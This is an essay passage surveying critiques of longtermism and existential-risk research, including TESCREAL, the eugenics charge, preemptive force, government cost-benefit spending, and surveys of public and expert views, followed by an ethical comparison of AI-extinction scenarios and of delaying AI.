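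On this approach, a civilisation with the best possible technology could contain an enormous amount of well-being, especially if its members were posthuman. Failing to reach that future would be an existential catastrophe, so we have an overwhelming duty to prevent it, by exceptional means if necessary. The three beliefs support one another, but people can hold them separately. For example, a transhumanist who wants to live for a thousand years may see no point in creating extra people, and so no duty to fill the galaxy with them.

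Cremer and Kemp call the approach an "ideal type", a simplified model that real writers match to different degrees, just as capitalist countries can have different laws. One dissenting writer therefore doesn't refute their account. But for the same reason, a researcher's use of Bostrom's definition doesn't show that she wants posthumans to exist.

They counted citations to show how dominant the approach is. By May 2021, Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper with an alternative framework had 24. Bostrom's papers had been out for longer, but they still averaged about 39 citations each per year since publication, against 8 for the newer paper. That gap is smaller than the one between the totals.

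Cremer and Kemp's main objection is that a small and unusual group has defined the risk for everyone. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and total utilitarians must be fewer still. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men. Cremer and Kemp admit that an unpopular theory may be true. Every moral theory was also a minority view in the survey of philosophers, including deontology, which bases ethics on duties and rules and got 26 per cent.

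One reply is that people specialise. Longtermists who accept the total view care about extinction more than almost anyone, so we should expect many of them in a small field devoted to it, just as animal lovers fill animal charities. People with other values run nearly everything else. This is a good answer to a complaint about who writes the papers, but a weaker one once governments act on them, because people outside the field may then have to live under policies it recommends. The published version, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), mentions that Boris Johnson cited Ord while prime minister, and that a think tank was passing advice from existential risk scholars to the British government.

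Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. This would work well for estimating the chance that a pandemic kills most people, but not for studying Bostrom's "flawed realisation", because nobody can look for flawed futures without deciding what counts as a flaw.

In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. She said some of the disagreements were about whether effective altruist funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. This is only her account, but a field can look more united in print than it is if critics worry about their salaries.

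### Seven ideologies and a family tree

Gebru and Torres make a broader and harsher claim in their 2024 *First Monday* paper on TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence fairly soon. Modern cosmists want people to settle space and merge with their technology, which makes them hard to tell apart from extropians.

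According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading figures, reports on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that the seven ideologies share ancestors and members, expect either utopia or doom, show discriminatory attitudes, and have great influence through rich supporters.

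The ancestry begins with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics". Early eugenicists wanted people they considered fit to have more children, and tried to stop others from having any. Gebru and Torres say a second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the possibility of "improving" people within a single generation. They regard the TESCREAL ideologies as the main example of this second wave. They argue that the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) continues the same project, because its leaders hope to create a superior being.

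*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, states that racism, sexism and other old eugenicist attitudes "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". It also accuses that movement of talking about safety to avoid accountability. Cremer and Kemp never mention this eugenicist ancestry when they set out their three pillars, and someone could accept their criticism while completely rejecting Gebru and Torres's.

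Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific job but can't properly test one whose uses are undefined. Engineers know roughly what loads a bridge will carry, whereas the makers of a system meant to do anything can't list what it will be used for. Many of the people they criticise would agree, and Yudkowsky wants governments to ban such systems for related reasons.

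### What they share

The Extropians' mailing list is one of many signs that the movements overlap. Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", also wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. The movements share donors too. Cremer and Kemp record that Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute and advised the Cambridge centre, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned existential risk.

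The movements also share a hope. In the magazine Farsight, Torres describes it as a future in which advanced technology brings abundance and immortality, and trillions of trillions of people live in a posthuman civilisation among the stars. But people can share this hope without learning it from one another. Kessler counts Jeff Bezos's plan for a trillion people in space as longtermist language, but Bezos was talking about space colonies when he left school in 1982, decades before anyone called themselves a longtermist.

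Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, defends the movements but thinks the label "TESCREAL" has a use. Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite policies on AI, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would strike a medieval peasant as agreeing on a lot, such as elections and the right to criticise rulers.

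Brennan argues that it is a mistake to treat the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to live for ever or settle space, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. Gebru and Torres don't quite deny this. According to Globaia's notes on their paper, not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views, and their claim is about what drives the race to build AGI.

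The acronym also groups beliefs such as longtermism with communities such as rationalism and effective altruism, whose members argue with one another. Singer, whose essay on famine inspired effective altruism, fits poorly with longtermism. He doubts that we live at a uniquely important moment, and he has suggested that helping people out of poverty is about as likely to improve the long-term future as anything else.

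Beard and Torres's history, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, also counts against a simple answer. It divides the study of existential risk into three waves and describes only the first as built on an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview. Torres co-wrote it, so at least one of the label's inventors recognises that the field has changed.

### One destination, opposite policies

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares texts from Yudkowsky's institute, Andreessen and DAIR. Yudkowsky's institute presents AI as a threat to human survival and wants countries to act together against it. Andreessen presents technology as the only unlimited source of growth, and regulation and stagnation as the enemy. DAIR puts fairness and the redistribution of power first, and its text neither expresses fear of extinction nor celebrates growth. These are only three sources, chosen because they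 differ, so the comparison can't show how most people in AI think.

Torres would say that effective altruists and effective accelerationists disagree only about how to reach the future they want. In an article that DAIR's page quotes, Torres wrote that the two groups' visions of the future "are more or less identical". Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a while, according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, though he may have been mocking the term.

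*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) shows that people who share a hope of expanding into space can reach very different conclusions about AI. Some accelerationists say that humanity loses a galaxy with each year of delay. The *Overview* replies that we would lose the whole cosmos if we went extinct, so even someone who cares about galaxies should wait until the risk is negligible, for instance below 0.001 per cent per century. Bostrom made this argument in 2003, and the *Overview* uses it against people who share his premises. Someone who makes the argument isn't necessarily a techno-utopian, since one can argue from an opponent's assumptions without accepting them.

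Whether these movements form a single ideology depends on what the label is meant to explain. A single label helps newcomers understand why technology executives talk about galaxies, but it hardly helps predict whether someone will support a bill to stop the training of larger models. For example, Gebru and Torres's list of influential supporters includes both Moskovitz, who funds AI safety research, and Andreessen, who has called concern about AI safety the enemy.

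### The eugenics charge

Julian Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, soon after he proposed the name "transhumanism". This connects transhumanism to eugenics, but the Extropians took more from science fiction and libertarian politics than from Huxley, and libertarians were unlikely to support a state that decides who may have children.

Bostrom's 2002 paper contains a more direct trace of eugenics. He lists "dysgenic" pressures, a term from the eugenics movement, among the reasons humanity might never become posthuman. He writes that advanced societies may need enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places intellectual achievement seems to go with having fewer children. If that lasted long enough, he argues, we might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species".

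Bostrom then gives reasons not to worry. IQ scores rose sharply during the twentieth century, although he says it was unclear whether real abilities rose too. He writes that parents may soon be able to choose genes linked to intelligence and health, and that natural evolution is in any case so slow that other developments will make the issue irrelevant. He thought this class of disaster much less probable than sudden extinction and didn't want it to dominate anyone's thinking.

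He raised the old eugenicists' fear and mostly dismissed it, but all his reasons are about whether the decline will happen. He doesn't question whether achievement is a good measure of inherited ability, or mention what governments did to people because of this fear, including the sterilisation of more than 60,000 in the United States. Still, deleting the entry wouldn't change anything he says about superintelligence.

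Bostrom's 1996 email to the Extropians is much worse. In it he claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur. In his 2023 apology he repudiated the email and said he did not support eugenics as people usually understand the term. He also said possible genetic differences between groups were outside his expertise, which many readers took as a refusal to reject the idea. The philosopher Alice Crary calls the apology itself racist in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, though Oxford accepted it as sincere.

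Crary also cites Beckstead's remark about saving lives in rich countries. In a note he later added to his thesis, Beckstead denied that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and said that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. Crary replies that he hasn't disavowed the reasoning. That seems fair, because his argument was about whose survival would affect the future most, not whose life had more intrinsic value, and it could lead to the same unequal treatment.

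Defenders of enhancement usually answer the eugenics charge by pointing to consent. A woman who is offered a genetic test by a clinic can decide for herself, unlike one whose government sterilises her against her will. This moral difference is enormous, but it doesn't settle whether the word "eugenics" applies, because some of Galton's followers also used persuasion, such as lectures and prizes for healthy families. Free choices can also cause harm when many people make the same one. If nearly all parents avoid having a child with a certain disability, the few people who still have it may receive less support and face more contempt.

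The step from there to AI is the weakest in the argument. Building a computer program doesn't involve human reproduction or change anyone's genes. The ambition to build AI is also older than Huxley's essay. In 1955, two years before the essay, the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College based on the idea that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Gebru and Torres can reply that transhumanists revived this goal after most researchers had settled for narrower ones. That is a reasonable claim about DeepMind and some other companies, but it connects the project to eugenics only distantly and doesn't make eugenics its source.

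### When does an idea's origin matter?

Rejecting an idea because of its origin is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The eugenicist Francis Galton introduced regression to statistics, and his follower Karl Pearson, also a eugenicist, developed the standard measure of correlation. A researcher who checks hiring software for racial bias may well use both, and their history doesn't make her results false.

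The origins of a claim can matter when we have to take someone's word for it. Estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone depend heavily on personal judgement. If ten forecasters read the same books, attended the same workshops and rely on the same foundation for funding, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached the same figure separately, though their estimates might still be right.

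People can also inherit assumptions from a tradition without noticing. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have both pictured intelligence as a line that runs from a mouse past a village idiot and Einstein to a superintelligence far beyond. Critics trace this single scale to IQ testing and the eugenicists who promoted it. This history is a reason to check the assumption, which is doubtful because today's AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. But a system with uneven abilities could still be dangerous if it were good at breaking into computers or designing viruses.

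The origin of the idea of AI risk matters most directly to the question of whose values set the research agenda. Suppose one researcher wants to study how inequality makes societies fragile, and another how a superintelligence might deceive its makers. If most of the money comes from people who worry about superintelligence, the second project will probably go ahead and the first may not. Over twenty years, this can change what a field knows, even if nobody says anything false. Gleiberman's "Trojan horse" theory is that the movement's leaders also hid their real aims, but the funding would have this effect even if they had always been open about them.

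### The political objection

Crary's main complaint would remain even if the movements had no connection with eugenics. She thinks effective altruists can't see injustice because they compare interventions, such as a vaccine or a school programme, by the well-being each produces per dollar. Suppose a mine poisons a river and the villagers downstream fall ill. A charity can easily count the patients it treats, but the value of a campaign for the villagers' right to refuse the mine is much harder to measure, so the charity gets the funding and the mine stays open.

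She argues that this explains why billionaires like the movement, which encourages them to give money away without questioning how they got it. Private foundations also receive large tax exemptions, so donors decide how to use money that voters could otherwise have controlled. In her view, longtermists make matters worse by treating disasters that humanity would survive as less urgent. She is especially angry about their treatment of climate change, which is already killing people and harms racialised and Indigenous groups most. MacAskill's "best guess" that some people would survive fifteen degrees of warming strikes her as chillingly casual.

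The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer argue that nothing in principle stops effective altruists from supporting social movements or using evidence from sociology and political theory. Crary answers that effective altruists' detached point of view is the problem, because people can't recognise an injustice without knowing its history.

Effective altruists can support political change, though their method often leads them away from it, as Crary says. The campaign against lead in turmeric worked through a regulator and still had measurable results. Open Philanthropy also spent years funding efforts to reduce imprisonment in the United States, but it spun that programme off in 2021, partly because it thought grants for global health did more good per dollar.

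Brennan disputes the charge that longtermists must care less about climate change than other people do. If warming has a one in a thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe, as Ord estimates, Brennan argues that people who care about future generations should want far stronger action than most governments take, perhaps even a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is more likely to destroy us, which is a disagreement about facts. This answers the charge about climate, but it doesn't help much with Crary's worry about people who are dying now, because ranking causes by extinction risk still leaves them out.

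Kessler objects to how longtermists think about time. People who believed in steady progress saw the present as one stage in a long process and looked to the past for proof that things were improving. Longtermists see the present as uniquely dangerous and important, but only because the future depends on it, and they have little need for the past. Kessler draws on the German critic Walter Benjamin, who wrote in 1940 that stories of progress leave behind the people who don't fit into them.

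Kessler's suggested remedy is to recover what such a story leaves out. One of his examples is the Codrington plantation in Barbados, where the work of enslaved people produced wealth that went to All Souls College in Oxford. Philosophers in Oxford have the time and money to plan humanity's future partly because others lost control of their own futures. This is a good reason to let more people take part in the planning.

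He is less fair to Bostrom, whom he accuses of seeing the Holocaust and the slave trade as "mere ripples". Bostrom's passage mentions neither, although it does include the Second World War. The same paper classes both genocide and permanent enslavement as terminal for the people who suffer them.

### Force as a last resort

Critics are most alarmed that Bostrom, in his 2002 paper, would allow force against a country that refuses to regulate nanotechnology, even before it has attacked anyone. He wrote that the country's decision to go ahead without regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", since it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

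Bostrom limited intervention to cases in which failing to act would lead to existential catastrophe "with high probability", and he said it should be no larger than necessary. He also wanted the public to accept the idea in advance, because democracies might otherwise be too slow. He seems to have been more interested in getting voters used to the idea than in asking them whether it was right.

Suppose a war would kill 50 million people and would certainly stop a programme that might kill everyone. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the war saves lives in expectation if the programme has more than about a 1 in 160 chance of killing them. If we add the 10^16 people who could live on Earth in future, a chance of about 1 in 200 million is enough. Bostrom's condition of high probability is much stricter than either figure, so he must have based it on more than this arithmetic,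 but he doesn't explain what. A reader who trusted only the arithmetic could drop the condition.

Crary says that even longtermists who oppose violence offer "frighteningly few safeguards" against this kind of reasoning. Brennan answers that someone who concludes that a massacre would save the world is far more likely to have reasoned badly than to be right, so they should refuse to act on the conclusion. Many effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means following an argument only until its conclusions become absurd or monstrous. Brennan admits that they can't say exactly where to stop or why, but most people keep their promises and refrain from murder without a complete theory of when exceptions apply.

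The same dispute has come up over AI. Torres criticises Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that develop advanced AI, even if they have nuclear weapons. Brennan points out that nuclear powers have weighed the risk of war against other dangers since 1945, and that Torres also favours a moratorium on AI research. A moratorium that nobody enforces may not stop anyone, so Torres needs to say how theirs would be enforced. But states usually threaten force over dangers that both sides recognise, such as an invasion. A strike on a data centre would look like an unprovoked attack to anyone who doesn't believe that the data centre could kill everyone.

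Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that measures against a catastrophe do more harm than good. They want wider democratic control over those measures, because the people who would suffer from a mistake could then object before anyone made it. Voters make terrible mistakes too. A citizens' assembly can't act within hours, but most choices about AI have taken years.

### What a survey would have to ask

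Cremer and Kemp have shown that the field took its definitions from a few texts with an unusual philosophy. Gebru and Torres have shown that people and money moved between the seven movements, and that some leading figures said racist things, but their collection of quotations doesn't show how many members share such attitudes. Brennan has shown that people who share the same premises can want opposite policies, but gives no figures for how many effective altruists reject transhumanism.

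Surveys could partly settle whether these movements form a single ideology. The 2023 survey of AI researchers consisted mainly of forecasting questions, so it doesn't show what they think about posthumans or the value of extra lives. A better survey would include questions about particular claims instead of labels, such as whether it would be good to create more happy people, whether it would be a tragedy if humanity stayed on Earth with today's technology, whether parents should be free to choose their children's genes, and whether the state should have any say in that choice.

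If 30 per cent of AI workers accept each of three such claims and the answers are unrelated, only 2.7 per cent will accept all three. If people who accept one claim tend to accept the others, the share could be close to 30 per cent. The survey would also need a comparison group, such as bankers or civil engineers of similar age, sex and education, because young male graduates in California may like the idea of space travel whether or not they work on AI. The same comparison would show whether racist or sexist views are more common among people who build AI than among their peers.

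A few founders and investors make most of the important decisions, so to test the claim that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, researchers would have to find out what those people believed before they started their companies. A survey of ordinary staff wouldn't be enough. Researchers would also have to find out whether companies without ties to the movements behave differently. DeepSeek in China has also declared AGI its goal. If companies like it race just as hard, profit and national rivalry may explain most of the race, although these companies may only be trying to keep up with rivals whose founders had read Bostrom.

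## Can one fear extinction by AI without accepting this philosophy?

Somebody could reject every belief in such a survey and still fear that AI will kill them. They might think that creating extra happy people doesn't improve the world, and that humanity should stay on Earth with roughly its present technology. If they also believe AI has a real chance of killing everyone now alive, they have enough reason to worry.

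Lowering the probability of everyone's death by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives in expectation (0.001 × 8 billion), about the population of New York City. This calculation leaves out future generations, but it still uses expected value and adds up lives across different people.

### What a government might pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists not to ask governments for a longtermist policy, because the usual longtermist argument would justify extreme policies. A government that saw the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have reason to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and voters would soon remove it from office.

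Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war to get a risk of at least 17 per cent over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade. That gives the average American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

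They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death, if a catastrophe kills five people in nine | 0.055 percentage points |
| Lives saved in expectation among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
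| Value after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part of that value going to Americans already alive | $517 billion |

The $7 million is the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, which is based on how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. Most of the other inputs are cautious too. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3 per cent discount rate and a fall in risk of half a percentage point, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

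The weakest input is the assumption that the package would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This restates the assumption without giving much evidence for it. If the risk is 1.85 per cent a decade, the package has to remove only about a twentieth of it, but if the risk is ten times lower, the package has to remove more than half. The moral assumptions are ones a transport department would use, but the probabilities come largely from Ord, so people who distrust the movement's forecasts have reason to distrust this result.

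Shulman and Thornley would put most of the money towards pandemics and up to $10 billion towards AI safety and governance. By their cautious estimates, the AI spending would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The main exception is that it would not build refuges to help survivors rebuild civilisation, because these do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should try to persuade the public to pay for such refuges.

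### Why extinction might be worse than eight billion deaths

Many people feel that the end of humanity would be worse than the deaths alone, even if they wouldn't measure the difference by the number of people who would never be born. In *The Precipice*, Ord offers several explanations of why it would be worse that don't depend on the total view.

One argument for preventing extinction is based on our debt to the past. Everyone alive has inherited languages, crops, medicines and laws from the roughly hundred billion people who came before. Ord draws on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. We can't repay the dead, but we can pass on what they left us. Even someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing could care about extinction for this reason.

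Ord also treats humanity as though it were a single person with virtues and vices. A teenager who risks the next sixty years for an evening's fun is imprudent, and a civilisation that risks everything for slightly faster growth seems imprudent in the same way. The comparison needs a further premise, because risking humanity's future is imprudent only if that future is worth having.

His appeal to cosmic significance starts from the possibility that the universe has no other intelligent life. If so, our extinction would leave nobody to understand the stars, or to do anything because it is right. This argument is weaker if aliens are common. It also isn't a reason to preserve human beings in particular, since a machine that killed us and went on to study the stars might have the same significance.

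Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, would have found that last possibility appalling. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argued that older moral codes dealt mainly with how people treat their neighbours, whereas modern technology lets one generation decide whether there will be any later ones. He thought our first duty is to ensure that human beings continue to exist and live in a genuinely human way. In his view, we owe this duty to the idea of humanity rather than to future individuals, because no particular future person has a right to be born.

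Jonas also argued that when forecasts conflict, we should give more weight to the bad one. He held that nobody may stake the existence of humanity, however large the prize. This rule forbids many of the gambles that expected-value reasoning allows. It is harder to apply when either choice could end in disaster, for example if slowing AI leaves us without a defence against an engineered plague.

Jonas shared Bostrom's fear of extinction but few of his hopes. He distrusted plans to redesign human beings. He also doubted that abolishing death would be a blessing, because a world in which nobody died would have room for hardly any children, and children see things afresh.

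In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who doesn't believe in life after death, argued that we depend on other people living on after us. Suppose you will live to a normal age, but you know that a meteor will destroy all human life thirty days after your death. Or suppose everyone has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Neither would shorten your own life, but according to the London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike*, Scheffler predicts "profound dismay" and a general loss of meaning.

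A cancer researcher who expects a cure in sixty years would clearly have little reason to continue. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists political activism, protecting the environment and building institutions as other activities that would suffer, and possibly even music, philosophy and the pleasures of food. If Scheffler is right, people are less selfish than they seem, because their own lives go badly unless strangers live on after them.

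Scheffler is guessing about psychology, and people might adapt better than he expects. They could still look after one another and play the piano. But someone with a person-affecting view can accept his argument, since the people who lose are alive now. The argument also assumes only a fairly modest future, because the cancer researcher needs successors for decades or centuries. Most scientists carry on cheerfully although they know that the Earth will eventually become uninhabitable. Scheffler's argument therefore gives us a reason to prevent extinction in the next few centuries, but no reason to value 10^52 later lives.

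### An objection on behalf of each person

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an action is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. They think people may reject a rule only because of what it would do to individuals, so a million small complaints don't add up to a large one.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied contractualism to extinction in 2017. She considered four reasons extinction might be wrong: people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would end, living people would suffer or die, and people who knew it was coming would be traumatised. She argued that only the last two count for a contractualist, because only they give somebody a complaint. If an AI killed everyone, eight billion people would have a complaint. But if everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, it is hard to see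 who would have been wronged.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that Finneron-Burns and another philosopher, Johann Frick, assume too quickly that never existing can't harm people. They note that both philosophers still think causing extinction would be wrong, for other reasons. Frick's reason is that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as many people think a species or an ancient language is. *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) argues against extra values of this kind, on the grounds that they inevitably lead to conflicts. For instance, if humanity's existence is valuable in itself, that could be a reason to keep it going even if every later generation would be miserable.

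None of these disputes makes much difference to the central fear about AI. If a company thinks its new system has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and launches it anyway, each of us can complain that it risked our lives without asking, whether or not humanity has value in itself. But a person dying of cancer might complain just as strongly about a decision to wait, because the system might have helped to find a cure.

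### What people say when asked

Psychologists have tested Parfit's thought experiment on the public. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 and 100 per cent dying. Those who chose the second considered extinction uniquely bad.

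Other participants read changed versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to think about the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, humanity would reach a very long and happy future unless everyone died. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
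|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no further details | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras die | 44 | 35 | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47 | 29 | not asked | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder about the long term | 50 | 39 | not asked | not asked |
| People die, with a utopia for the survivors' descendants | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The last column comes from only 65 people, whom Schubert and colleagues recruited through effective altruist newsletters and similar groups, but the gap in the first row is very large. Most people answered as if they were counting only deaths. Yet in a separate American sample, 78 per cent called extinction bad, and most felt strongly that humanity should prevent it. Asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the same sample gave an average answer near the midpoint of the scale, so the public doesn't seem to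 hold the total view with much conviction.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that people neglect the long term and might find extinction uniquely bad if they thought about it more carefully. The results fit this, but the utopia version changed several things at once. It was the only version in which participants read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some may have been responding to that loss rather than to the loss of trillions of happy descendants.

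*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) later found some support for that. It surveyed people in the United States and China, and between 66 and 70 per cent in each sample called extinction within a century bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. These reasons are closer to the views of Burke and Jonas than to Bostrom's calculations.

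The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing it became society's highest priority. For the median Chinese participant, the figures were 15 and 40 per cent. When Coleman and colleagues asked another group of Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In a further experiment, the researchers taught some participants to use expected value, with worked examples and practice questions. The training didn't change how highly people ranked extinction, but it lowered their median estimate of its likelihood from 12 to 5 per cent.

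### Why the researchers say they are worried

Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. They admit that slightly rewording the question in an earlier survey changed the answers implausibly. Such surveys also provide little evidence of why researchers are worried.

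In a smaller survey, published in 2025, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about catastrophic risk. 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about it, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. Most of the concerned experts therefore can't have been persuaded by that argument, at least under that name. However, the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, so reading about them may make people more worried.

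When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he no longer thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He was impressed that thousands of copies of one digital model can each study something different and then share what they have learned almost at once, whereas people have to explain things to one another slowly. He also pointed out that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. The exception he usually gives is a baby, which can control its mother because she evolved to respond to its crying.

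Yoshua Bengio changed his mind at about the same time, after using ChatGPT. In explaining why, he has often mentioned his children and his young grandson. His technical worry is that companies are training systems to pursue goals in the world while nobody knows how to make sure those goals are safe. In 2025 he started a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that would help people understand things without having goals of its own.

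Stuart Russell has made a similar case for longer. In *Human Compatible* he compares our position with that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on what people decide, mainly because people are cleverer. He thinks engineers make a mistake when they design AI to pursue a fixed objective, because the machine may sacrifice anything important they forget to include.

These men worry that people could lose control of AI within the lifetimes of their own relatives, and their reasoning doesn't depend on counting people who haven't been born. It isn't entirely independent of the movements, though. Russell's book cites both Omohundro and Bostrom, and Hinton also argues that machines will seek control because it helps with almost any goal. They adopted the argument about how machines might behave without needing the moral theory.

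### Where the philosophy changes the answer

The movements' moral theory makes more difference in cases where people disagree about what counts as a loss. The table compares three such cases. Common-sense morality here means the usual mixture of beliefs, such as that numbers matter somewhat and that killing is worse than failing to save. Its verdicts are less certain because it isn't a precise theory.

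| Case | Total view | Person-affecting view | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing AI successors replace humanity | Perhaps an improvement | A catastrophe if they kill us, perhaps no loss if we die out by choice | Murder if they kill us, probably a sad end otherwise |
| Humanity lives on at today's technology for ever | An immense loss | A loss for people now alive if AI would have extended their lives | A good outcome, with some regrets |
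| People delay an AI that would end ageing by 20 years to cut extinction risk by one percentage point | Delay | Don't delay | Unclear |

**AI successors.** If machines kill eight billion people who would each have lived another 40 years, 320 billion years of life are lost. A trillion machine minds would together live that many years in less than four months. If those minds are conscious and as happy as we are, a total utilitarian has to accept that their happiness more than makes up for the loss, unless humanity would have created as much by surviving. Most total utilitarians would rather have both people and machines, but their theory gives people no special claim to survive.

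On a person-affecting view, the machines' happiness can't compensate anyone for being killed. This objection doesn't apply if people have fewer and fewer children and leave the world to machines, because no one is killed. Part of the difficulty is that it's unclear what we are trying to preserve. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, observes that philosophers haven't agreed on what the word means. If it means a biological species, the machines have replaced humanity, but on Bostrom's wider definition humanity has survived.

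On the total view, keeping **today's technology for ever** would be a disaster because far more people could live across the universe than on Earth. It can also be bad on a person-affecting view. People now alive would lose a great deal if superintelligence would have given them another 1,400 years instead of 40, but perhaps very little if ageing is incurable. By common sense, a billion peaceful years is probably good enough, although nobody would ever find a better treatment for dementia.

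Suppose that 60 million people die every year, that a successful AI would immediately stop all of these deaths, and that a failed one would kill all eight billion of us. If we delayed AI by 20 years, 20 × 60 million, or 1.2 billion, people would die in the meantime. If the delay cut the risk of failure by one percentage point, it would save an expected 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million, lives. Counting only these deaths, 15 times as many people would die from the delay as would be saved by it. A one-point cut in risk would justify a delay of about 16 months.

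The assumption that AI would stop every death is generous. If it stopped only half of them, the delay would still lead to 600 million preventable deaths. An earlier launch would also have saved these people only if it succeeded, so a 10 per cent risk of failure reduces the expected number of preventable deaths by about a tenth. Neither correction is enough to justify waiting 20 years.

Bostrom's simplest model from 2026 allows an even shorter delay, only about five months, for the same percentage point. The difference arises because Bostrom gives everyone a constant one in forty chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The model gets the average remaining lifespan roughly right but puts too many deaths in the early years, so it overestimates the harm of a short delay by a factor of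 about three.

Counting deaths also treats a 90-year-old and a nine-year-old alike. Bostrom discusses the "full cup" view, on which living far beyond 70 adds little to a good life. Anyone who holds this view should accept longer delays, because the old then have less to gain from an early launch and the young have more to lose. He rejects the view because he expects the medicine to restore people's health as well as prolong their lives. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, which is another reason for caution. But people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so he thinks we should launch sooner if we give priority to the worst off.

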